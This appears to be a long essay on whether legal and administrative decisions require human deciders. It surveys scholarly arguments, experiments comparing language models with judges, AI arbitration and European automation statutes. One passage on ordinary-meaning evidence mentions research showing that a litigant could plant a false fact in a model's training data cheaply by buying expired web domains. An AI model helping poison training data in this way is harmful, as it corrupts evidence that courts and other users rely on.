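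Conventionalists need not accept that "conventional" means "arbitrary", as people often assume. In *Social Ontology* (2006), Searle points out that facts can depend on collective acceptance and still be objective. Someone who tries to pay with a withdrawn banknote is mistaken about its value. There can also be good reasons to prefer one convention to another. For example, it matters a great deal whether the developer of a faulty medical program or the injured patient bears the cost, because only the developer could have tested the program. A conventionalist can therefore insist on human judges as firmly as anyone else, but has to defend them by what they do for defendants and the public, and would have to give them up if another arrangement served them better.

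## The view that only the quality of the decision matters

When a housing agency wrongly refuses someone a home, they need the home above all, and learning that a person made the mistake would be little comfort. Some people conclude that the state owes everyone a good decision, whoever or whatever makes it. On this view, the state should use human judges and officials only if they decide better than the alternatives.

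In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives an example that shows the appeal of this view. Flint, Michigan had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using the tool and let people choose where to dig. The digs then turned up defective pipes far less often. It's hard to see what anyone gained from the change. But pipes are an easy case, because digging one up shows whether the prediction was right.

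Quality can include speed, privacy and equal treatment as well as accuracy. But defenders of the view have to say what makes a decision good without mentioning who made it, because the view would be empty if a decision could count as better just for being made by a person.

### Huq's search for a justification

Huq considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare claims and bail. He points out that people are already involved in all of them, because someone has to choose the type of model, the data it learns from and what it should predict. A right to human involvement would therefore change nothing unless it required a person to step in after the machine has classified someone, so its supporters have to explain why the timing matters.

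One possible explanation is that people would catch the machine's mistakes. Huq thinks machines usually make fewer mistakes overall than people on tasks that both could do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases, which found that using a program instead of judges could have cut the share of released people who reoffended from 20% to 10%. He notes that critics doubt whether anyone can predict violence by particular individuals. A program's errors may also fall more heavily on one racial group, and researchers have proved that the common ways of equalising error rates between groups almost always conflict. Huq replies that human decisions face the same conflict and usually involve more errors.

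Another explanation is that people value taking part in decisions about themselves, even if it doesn't change the result. Huq doubts that the law gives participation much weight, since most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer who speaks for them. He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating when a stranger goes through their failings and ranks them in a few minutes, and an automated decision could avoid that.

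Huq also considers people who accept that a decision was correct but hope that an official will show mercy. He replies that nobody has a right to mercy, so mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision. His argument is incomplete, because a prisoner can have a right to ask for a pardon without a right to receive one.

Perhaps the state must at least give reasons for its decisions. Huq replies that it often gives none, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that designers build reasons into an algorithm. Those reasons may justify using the system, but they don't explain why it refused a particular person's claim, which is usually what that person wants to know.

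Huq responds to the objection, which Susienka also raises, that machines judge people by statistics about others. He answers that many fair rules, such as seat belt laws, ignore individual differences. He takes the objection more seriously when the state blames someone for a past act, and illustrates it with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's eyesight may be faulty. Statistical evidence like the owner's would be the same whatever a person had done, so punishing people because of it would not deter them. This is a good reason not to convict anyone on statistics alone, but it applies to human judges too. Huq adds that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions,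 not to establish guilt.

Finally, Huq considers two effects on society as a whole: requiring a person might slow down a state that would otherwise launch lethal drones too freely, and officials with some discretion can help the law adapt. Huq accepts that these may be reasons to keep people in certain roles, but denies that they give each individual a right to a human decision. This concession is significant because a task may need a person even if nobody has a right to one.

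### Catherine Taylor's appeal

The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems a strong argument for letting people appeal to a human, but Huq replies that we should count the errors in all cases, not just hers.

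Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and all 1,000 appeal. The reviewers correct 40 of the 50 mistakes, but they also overturn 95 of the 950 correct refusals. The appeals raise the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 105. Huq calls the undeserving applicants "Elizabeth Taylors", and expects who appeals to depend more on wealth and education than on the merits of the case.

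Huq supports this argument with studies in which officials who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate, and with the history of American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. He concludes that an agency should repair a faulty system for everyone instead of correcting its decisions one at a time.

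However, the count of 50 against 105 treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone a home is three times as bad as wrongly giving one, the appeals reduced the harm from 150 units to 125 and were worth having. We can't determine the right weighting from error rates alone. Repairing the system also wouldn't help Taylor in the meantime, and an agency may learn that its system needs repair only because people like her complain.

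*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes the latter point in defence of a compromise in which agencies could keep using rules derived from data, but individuals could argue that a rule does not suit their case. Their arguments would also help to show where the rule fails. Huq would object that new facts are useless if the law has already listed the facts that count. This objection holds for a simple tax assessment or a council's income threshold, but the law has no such list for "exceptional hardship", so a claimant's unexpected facts may be the most important ones.

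Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. Huq adds that the system should respect due process, privacy and equality, but leaves the details for later work. He limits the proposal to tasks that suit machines. In 2020, he thought decisions with an ethical element would not suit them for the foreseeable future.

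### Will people stop wanting human deciders?

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defends Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He argues that we should compare machines with the officials we actually have, who may treat people coldly or keep them waiting for years. If a machine does better, that is at least an initial case against a right to a human decision.

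Coglianese adds that customers already choose to avoid people in some transactions. The car dealer Carvana advertises how easily customers can sell a car through its app, and eBay offers buyers and sellers an automated way to settle disputes. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Coglianese predicts that calls for a right to a human decision may eventually fade, and that people may sometimes demand a right to a machine decision instead. Huq similarly suspects that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to our children.

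They may be right, but eBay is weak evidence about courts, because its customers chose to use the site and usually risk only the price of a purchase. A change in people's preferences also wouldn't settle what the state owes them, because people can get used to bad treatment as well as good. The prediction is more useful as a warning against relying on current preferences.

### Explanations from uncertain judges

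Tasioulas wants the reasons a court gives to be the ones that led to its decision. Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that even honest judges will often fail to meet this demand if they respond rationally to uncertainty about what they ought to do.

In Cox's example, a runaway self-driving car is heading for a crowded junction. A bystander, Turner, hacks into it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist, who sues. The judge finds two legal theories equally plausible. Saving the crowd is a complete defence under the first, but under the second Turner must pay, because the law should not let anyone use a person's body as a mere means. Under either theory, the other's answer is an obvious and serious mistake.

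Cox argues that the judge may then rationally flip a coin. But saying so in the judgment would be self-defeating, because under either theory the case is not a toss-up and a ruling based on a coin flip would be wrong. So the judge sets out the reasoning of whichever theory the coin selected, even though that reasoning, which may be perfectly good, didn't decide the case.

Exact ties are rare, but Cox argues that the same thing happens when one theory seems more likely than the other and the judge uses a subtler method than a coin. Still, the judge in the example considered both sides' arguments and can be made to defend the result, which is what Tasioulas's points about answerability and reciprocity require. Cox's argument therefore removes only some of the advantage that people claim for human judges.

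### Three rights to a human decision

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, is even more critical of the right than Huq. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he considers the right's purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". In an interview for the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop may be a good start but often won't protect people from bias or error.

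Adams-Prassl proposes involving people before, after and above the loop. In a council, for example, residents might help choose the software, claimants might challenge its results, and councillors might have the power to withdraw it. The aim is to protect human agency, meaning people's ability to shape and contest the systems that govern them. Someone who cares only about the quality of decisions could support the same measures, but would drop any that didn't lead to better decisions.

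Many governments have nevertheless endorsed some right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, reports that some people claim this right is becoming an international human right. But the ICML paper shows that the phrase "right to a human decision" covers three different rights: to contest a machine's decision before a human, to opt out of automated decisions, and to exclude machines altogether. These are much like the options Tasioulas lists.

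If only quality matters, a right to contest is justified wherever reviewers prevent more harm than they cause. A right to opt out is harder to justify if the human alternative is worse. An acne patient who prefers a less accurate doctor mostly risks their own health, but a benefit claimant who opts out in the hope of a lenient officer may get money that should have gone to someone else. A ban on machines is justified only while they decide worse than people. Taken literally, a ban would also stop a judge from reading a computed risk score, even if the judge still chose the sentence. The ICML paper warns that combining human and machine judgment in this way makes it increasingly difficult to tell whose decision it was.

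### Better by what standard?

The most serious objection to this view is that "better" presupposes an agreed standard, and interpretive decisions lack one. Cox calls the right to a better decision "cold comfort" when we don't know what would be better. Disagreement is only part of the problem, since an official deciding alone can be just as unsure which decision would be better.

Cox argues that it is irrational to choose the most plausible standard and build it into the software, because this ignores how much is at stake if the standard is wrong. Suppose Maria spends £60 a week travelling to look after her father. Her council is 90% confident that "exceptional hardship" does not cover the cost of caring for a parent, and programs its software accordingly, so the software refuses her claim. If the council's reading is right, granting the claim would have wasted a few hundred pounds, but if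 it is wrong, the refusal denies someone in serious need the help that the law promised. A small chance of the second mistake could well matter more than a large chance of the first, and a thoughtful officer would take that into account.

Building a single standard into software can also go wrong when the stakes are equal. Sometimes the favoured reading allows the council to grant or refuse a claim, while a rival reading requires it to grant the claim. Granting is then right on both readings, but software that applies only the favoured reading might still refuse.

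Cox admits that nobody knows how to weigh such possibilities in general, partly because rival theories may not share a scale for how serious a mistake is. But a machine need not be certain of one standard. Cox describes computer scientists' work on systems that are uncertain what people want from them, and so act cautiously and ask questions. The objection is therefore to fixing the standard in advance, which a legislature can also do without a machine.

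For this reason, Cox thinks we should ask how much to settle in advance. Drivers do well to decide beforehand never to swerve for squirrels, though the same policy would be dangerous with kangaroos. Courts may do better to settle less in advance, because part of their job is to work through hard cases. Cox also points out that Huq's exception for ethical decisions relied partly on what machines could not yet do. Since machines can now write plausible moral arguments, defenders of the view can't rely on that exception for long and need an answer about standards.

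In the tax case, people have an agreed standard for judging the decision, because the right answer is the figure that the law produces. They mostly have one for the acne prescription too, since doctors broadly agree that the aim is clearer skin with few side effects. Doctors might disagree about how many needless referrals to accept to avoid one missed problem, but they can still tell whether the software is doing its job.

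The objection holds for the hardship claim. To test the software's accuracy, the council would need a set of correct answers, and the obvious source is its officers' past decisions. A perfect score would only show that the software agreed with the officers, and any improvement on their judgement would count as an error. The council could show that the software made fewer errors that are wrong under any interpretation, such as getting Maria's rent wrong or treating two identical claims differently, but not that it was better at judging what is exceptional.

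It also holds for most of the prison sentence. Courts can check how well a program predicts reoffending, but people who think punishment should fit the crime may object to a longer sentence for a high-risk offender however accurate the prediction is. Huq accepts that we can't tell whether a difference between sentences is unwarranted without some idea of why we punish. This weakens his use of the sentencing guidelines, since some of the variation that followed might have been an improvement, although the racial disparities are hard to defend on any theory.

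But the lack of a standard doesn't favour human deciders either, because nobody can show that officers understand "exceptional hardship" better than the machine does. A council might still want someone who answers to voters to choose between the readings, but its reason would be legitimacy rather than quality. Councillors could meet that concern by choosing a reading once and letting software apply it, though they would risk settling too much in advance.

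## Can machines interpret law?

Some people who think interpretation needs a person also predict that machines will do it badly. Several teams have tested that prediction by giving language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cases that sitting judges decided in earlier experiments.

### A war crimes appeal

One of these cases is a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) changed some details and gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide it. In some versions the lower court had followed a weak precedent, and in others it had departed from it. The briefs also made the defendant either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four versions.

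The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. Tasioulas wants a court's stated reasons to be the ones that led to its decision, and these judges seem to have fallen short of that, perhaps without knowing it.

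Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports the opposite pattern among 91 students at elite American law schools, who were influenced by the precedent but not by sympathy.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students had. They then tried to make it decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy, but these attempts failed. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary suggests that this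 tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but failed prompts on a single model are weak evidence for that.

### A car accident

The other case raised a more routine question. When a car accident involves two American states with different laws, the court must first decide which state's law applies. Wyoming's fixed rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a vaguer standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. On these facts, the researchers took that to be the state where both parties lived.

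Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide the case. They varied whether the judge had to apply the rule or the standard, where the accident happened, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time. They add, in a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a law blog, that the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs and that those who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule.

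Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* puts the judges' score at 52% and lists results for the other models tested: Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50%. Language models therefore don't all follow the law strictly, and the tendency to do so seems to have come with greater ability.

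### A better judge or a worse one?

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote the view in Posner and Saran's earlier paper that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran also argue that a model that decides like a law student must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. Posner asked an audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

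The argument from students is weak because experienced judges, though probably better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness, could still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. The accident case is also a poor example of wise departures from the law. The judges did not favour the sympathetic party, and they seem to have drifted back to an old rule more out of habit than mercy.

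Whether GPT-5's perfect score is a success depends on what judges are supposed to do. Formalists think judges should apply the law as it stands and leave improvements to the legislature. They would welcome the score, and would be alarmed that a war criminal's chances on appeal depended on seeming likeable.

Hart's theory suggests different conclusions about the two states. Wyoming's rule plainly covers the accident, so a judge who misapplies it has made a mistake, and GPT-5 did better. But South Dakota's "most significant relationship" standard may leave more than one lawful answer, and Posner and Saran accept that a judge who seems to err under a standard may be using the freedom it allows. If so, GPT-5's score in South Dakota shows only that the model read the standard as the researchers did.

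Dworkin thought that even hard cases have a right answer, which a court finds by asking what best justifies the law as a whole. Chesterman, in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, notes that Dworkin denied that this meant a computer could find it, even one designed by an "electronic magician". A follower of Dworkin could defend a judge who set aside the weak precedent on principle. But sympathy for one defendant is a principle only if it reflects something that should count in every similar case. The judges in the war crimes experiment named no such consideration in their written reasons, so Dworkin's theory does little to defend them. It also leaves open whether GPT-4o had a good reason for following the precedent or just followed it.

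### Weighing rules against circumstances

Both experiments involved a narrow legal question. Deciding a claim of exceptional hardship or a prison sentence requires weighing a rule against the circumstances, which more recent studies have tested directly.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance the legal rule against the just outcome, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more so than people. Such rigidity is a serious fault in a system meant to apply a phrase like "exceptional hardship", which tells officers to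 look beyond the usual rule. However, the study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

Tests of newer models are more favourable. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with audio, images and text as evidence. Lawyers wrote up three judgments for each case: the one the court actually gave, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that argued from the story of the case without a proper legal basis. The researchers gave each model the evidence, the candidate statutes and some comparable precedents, but not the outcome. They then checked which judgment the model's decision most resembled in type of outcome and length of sentence.

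On the 128 evaluation cases, the four commercial models came closest to the court's own judgment 84% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 94% (GPT-5.6) of the time. Three freely available models ranged from 34% to 66%. The commercial models missed 53 times in total, and 39 of those misses were closest to the judgment that ignored the circumstances. The rigidity that Posner and Saran found therefore persists, but it now affects a small share of cases.

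Checking which of three judgments a model comes closest to is a forgiving test, because a model can come closest to the court's and still get the sentence wrong. The commercial models matched the court's sentence exactly in 68% to 85% of cases, which is still impressive given how much discretion many criminal laws leave. Tu and colleagues also built a system around one of the freely available models, raising its share of judgments closest to the court's from 55% to 85%. Among other things, the system gave the model notes on what courts had done in similar circumstances. When the researchers removed the notes, the model's mistakes shifted towards the rigid judgment. This suggests that some rigidity comes from a lack of examples, as Kant might have expected, rather than from the architecture.

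*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences with the judges' average instead of a single court's decision, and finds that every model's sentences were closer to that average than the judges' own. The researchers infer that models can sentence more accurately than judges when properly prompted. However, closeness to the average is good evidence of consistency but much weaker evidence of good judgement. If five judges would give the same offender two, three, four, five and six years, a program that always proposed four years would be closer to the average than four of them, even if it had not read the file.

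Consistency also depends on everyone using the same model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five models, which gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. Lawyers have long disagreed about this question. A court that adopted either model would get uniform answers, but whoever bought the software would have decided the question for the court, probably without realizing it.

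Choosing an outcome is also easier than arguing for it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. On average, the models got 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. One examiner complained that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". In August 2026, Lawfare published a more encouraging test, in which a newer model answered the questions judges had asked in TikTok's challenge to the American law against it. On one question, the model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge pressed him. The model did worse when a question included an invented ruling.

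### Language models and ordinary meaning

Judges can also consult a language model as they would a dictionary. American courts often ask what the words of a statute or contract would mean to an ordinary speaker, and in 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested that language models might help. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom found dictionaries unhelpful and asked chatbots, whose answers were that it could be. He disclosed this in a separate opinion, and the answers did not affect the outcome of the case. Kieffaber (2025) nevertheless calls the opinion law's "Deep Blue" moment, after the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

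Later that year, Newsom wrote a second opinion about whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at them. He asked three models the same question about the phrase ten times each. The answers varied in wording, but he was reassured that they largely agreed in substance.

A model's answer can depend on how the judge phrases the question. This is a bigger problem than chance variation, and repeating the same question doesn't reveal it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions of ordinary meaning in different formats and found that their answers were unstable. The researchers therefore argue against using models to interpret legal texts. Suppose a model says yes when a judge asks whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, but also says yes when asked whether the work falls outside landscaping. The judge can't then use either answer as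 evidence of what "landscaping" means.

Surveys have a similar weakness, because small changes in wording affect people's answers too. But survey respondents are at least the speakers whose usage is in dispute, and a litigant can't easily change how a whole population talks. A litigant with millions at stake might try to influence a model instead. A panellist in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* cited research by Google scientists showing that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60, for example by buying expired web domains.

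Even a stable and honest report of usage would often leave the legal question open, as with the bicycle in Hart's park. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* therefore criticises the promise that models can supply empirical evidence of meaning and so reduce the role of a judge's own choices. Coan and Surden's *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024) likewise argues that models cannot remove the need for human judgement in constitutional law. A judge who consults a model still has to choose which model to use, what to ask and how much weight to give the answer. These are good objections to treating the output as neutral evidence, but they are weaker when the output is openly an argument for one reading, as it was in the TikTok test.

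### AI arbitration

Private arbitration, in which parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their dispute, has gone further than the courts in offering machine decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large provider, opened its AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that rest entirely on documents, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). These disputes are a sensible place to start because nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying.

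The association explains the procedure in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Both parties must agree to use the system. They submit their claims and evidence, then check that the software has summarised them accurately. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator then acts as what Baum and Laux call a gate, reviewing the draft, revising it if necessary and issuing the award.

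A fact sheet from the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. These figures had little experience behind them at first, since the system had not issued an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm expected the system to expand to other kinds of case later that year. Until there are enough awards to study, nobody can tell how often the human arbitrators change the drafts or whether they should change them more.

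A rival product, Arbitrus, decides disputes without a human. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, assert that it already performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling it, so these claims need independent support. Even if Arbitrus interprets contracts well, customers risk winning an award that they can't enforce. A scholar told Bloomberg Government, in *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, that enforcement under the Federal Arbitration Act is questionable if no human signs off on the award.

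In public courts, software has mostly advised judges or drafted for them. Chesterman describes Chinese systems that warn a judge when a proposed outcome departs significantly from past cases, and a pilot in Suzhou of software that drafted the grounds and the sentence for simple criminal cases with one click. Posner said in his lecture that surveys suggest a majority of federal judges in the United States use AI tools in some way.

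### What performance can show

Machines' good performance on tests can refute the claim that they are unable to apply vague rules to new facts. The JusticeAxis results nearly do this for criminal sentencing, where the best models usually weighed the circumstances much as the courts had, or at least reached similar outcomes. Anyone who wants to reserve interpretive decisions for people would be unwise to rely on machines continuing to fail. Tests can also expose plain mistakes, as they did for the judges who misapplied Wyoming's rule.

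In open cases, however, these tests would count a better reading as an error, just as a test of hardship software against officers' past decisions would. Scores can mislead even when the right answer is known. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) had four models forecast every case argued in a term of the US Supreme Court, and found that the usual measures made the models look better than they were.

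A correct outcome also doesn't show why the machine reached it. Posner, like Tasioulas, considers this an obstacle to AI judges, although the war crimes experiment suggests that human judges' stated reasons can mislead too.

Posner ended up preferring a human even when the arguments are evenly balanced. In those cases, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A machine can flip a coin as well as any judge, so no test result could change his mind. His preference depends on who should be accountable for the outcome and who is entitled to choose it, and a machine could match the courts in every case without settling either question.

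## How the law separates decisions that may be automated

Several legislatures have already specified in statute which decisions need a person, without waiting for philosophers to agree. If the nature of a task determines whether it needs a person, the laws of different countries should divide decisions in roughly the same way. European countries share a data protection law and borrow from one another, so agreement between them would be weak evidence for this. Large differences would be more informative, because they would suggest that much of the division is a matter of choice.

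### Germany's bar on discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, is unusually explicit about which decisions may be automated. An authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if legislation permits this for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Authorities often have discretion, for example, over whether to order the owner of an illegal building to demolish it. A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether a case meets a vague legal condition, with only limited review by the courts, such as examiners have when they grade an essay.

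Authorities therefore cannot decide for themselves to automate. *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023) explains that programmers must adapt the software whenever the law changes, which may take a long time, so lawmakers should choose where to accept the delay. They have accepted it for only a few kinds of decision, such as online vehicle registration and notices demanding the broadcasting fee, a flat charge on almost every household.

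The finance committee of the German parliament defended the bar by arguing that exercising discretion and assessing an individual case both require a human act of will. Ludwigs and Velling see a more modest idea behind this argument, that automatic systems have *so far* been unable to do justice to individual cases. Better software could remove that obstacle, but it could not meet the committee's requirement of a human act of will.

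Parliament can still allow automated discretion in a particular field, if the constitution permits it, because the Act gives way to more specific statutes. Ludwigs and Velling therefore treat the bar as a warning to lawmakers. The bar constrains officials more. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars tend to regard an automated decision made without statutory permission as unlawful but not void, whereas one that called for discretion may have no legal effect at all.

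### Vague terms and single lawful options

German scholars disagree about whether the bar in section 35a covers vague terms such as "prevailing public interest". The courts review many such terms in full, checking whether the authority's reading was correct, not just reasonable. Legally, these terms have one right answer and leave the authority no margin of appreciation, so the wording of section 35a doesn't rule out automation. Some scholars would rule it out anyway, because these terms are as hard to apply as those that do leave a margin.

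Ludwigs and Velling reply that neither the wording nor the history of the section supports this extension. They also think the problem is smaller in practice. An authority that uses automation must still consider relevant facts that a person raises and the system would miss, so most complicated cases go to an official.

They are probably right about the statute, but their reading has an odd consequence. Under a German version of the hardship scheme, section 35a would reserve the choice of a percentage for an official, because that choice is discretionary. It would reserve the question of whether Maria's hardship is exceptional, which requires interpretation, only if the courts let the authority make the final judgment on what counts as exceptional. German law therefore separates these decisions more by how power is divided between authorities and courts than by whether they require interpretation.

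Another dispute concerns cases where discretion leaves only one lawful option. German police, for example, can usually choose whether to intervene, but must do so if someone's life is in danger. Ludwigs and Velling, like most of the scholars they cite, think the bar should not apply in such cases. But they would allow full automation only if a general reason, such as an internal guideline, has removed the choice. If the facts of the individual case have removed it, the software would first have to recognise this, which Ludwigs and Velling, writing in 2023, considered technically impossible for the time being. The criminal sentencing tests of 2026 suggest that software has since become much better at weighing individual facts.

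The whole test may depend on the present state of technology. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that some scholars treat the state of computing as a key criterion. German authorities mainly use deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and whose steps an official can trace. If that is why the law limits automation to standardised decisions, the limit should shift as programs improve. This explanation fits the concern for individual cases well, but it doesn't explain why the committee's "act of will" would matter.

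The German tax code has a looser test, which could adapt to new technology more easily. Tax offices may fully automate an assessment without a further statute, "provided there is no reason" for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a special section of the return. Ludwigs and Velling think that a vague term which is hard to apply is also a reason. Because the test depends directly on whether the case needs an official, it may leave more interpretation to officials than section 35a does.

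### Laws without the bar

Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 does not bar authorities from fully automating discretionary decisions. Ludwigs and Velling note that neither Article 5 nor the official explanation of the bill excludes them. The article requires authorities to check fully automated systems regularly for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to back any use of AI with suitable controls and legal remedies (Freistaat Bayern, *Art. 5 Digitalisierung von Staat und Verwaltung*). Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer add that authorities must offer advice and hearings by non-digital means. The lack of an exclusion is weaker than express permission, and European law still demands a legal basis. Even so, a decision that needs an official in Hesse might not need one in Bavaria.

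Sweden goes further, because section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act sets no condition about discretion. Since July 2018, the section has allowed a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. When proposing it, the government explained that authorities would not need a special statute for each kind of decision. Swedish authorities must still be objective, hear the people affected and give reasons, and a crude system may be unable to meet those duties in a difficult case. But officials have the same duties, so these don't reserve any task for a person.

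Austria used to require a person to approve every written decision, even when a computer produced thousands of them. In September 2026 the lower house of its parliament voted to drop that requirement for suitable matters, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The government's notes on an earlier draft, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, reject the German approach. According to the notes, discretion doesn't in itself rule out automation, because an authority can often decide in advance how it will use that discretion. For simple decisions, it could work out the typical cases beforehand and program the answers.

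The Austrian test is whether a matter is suitable for automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026) reports that Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible, told a parliamentary committee that only mass decisions would qualify, such as similar applications for subsidies, and not individual building permits. Those examples are a statement of policy, but regulations will settle which matters are suitable, and a later government could choose differently.

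Critics of the reform disagreed about what was missing. The campaign group epicenter.works accepted full automation for low-risk mass decisions that follow clear rules, but objected that the law gave too little weight to the difference between rule-based software and language models. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, accepted that nobody might approve the individual decision, but wanted a human being to bear final responsibility, whereas the draft attributed decisions only to "the authority". The bar's objection is about who answers for a decision, so it would apply to simple decisions as well as difficult ones.

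The reform also covers minor penalties, including fines that an authority sends to someone who probably knows the offender, such as the owner of a speeding car. If nobody pays within four weeks, the fine lapses and officials start looking for the driver. Such a fine is not a judgment against any particular person, so even someone who thinks that punishment needs a human judge might accept automating it.

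### Finland and the direction of the answer

Under Finland's 2023 legislation, by contrast, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it does not require case-by-case consideration. If it does, an official can assess the parts that need judgement and leave the rest to the software. Software made 96% of the about 3.76 million decisions at Finnish Customs in 2022.

Finland's constitution shaped this law by making officials responsible for the lawfulness of what they do in office. Parliament's constitutional law committee insisted that someone must still hold that responsibility when decisions are automated. The law therefore requires people to write the processing rules in advance and excludes systems that learn from data. An authority must also make a formal decision before introducing a system. Finnish Customs publishes its decisions, which state the reasons for automating, the date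 and the decision-maker. In Baum and Laux's terms, the responsible official sets limits in advance rather than acting as a gate.

When an importer asks Finnish Customs to review an earlier decision, software has been able to grant the request since January 2024, but only an official may refuse it. The facts and the legal question are the same either way, so the nature of the task can't fully explain why only a refusal needs a person. The obvious reason is that a refusal leaves someone worse off, and that person may want an explanation or a hearing.

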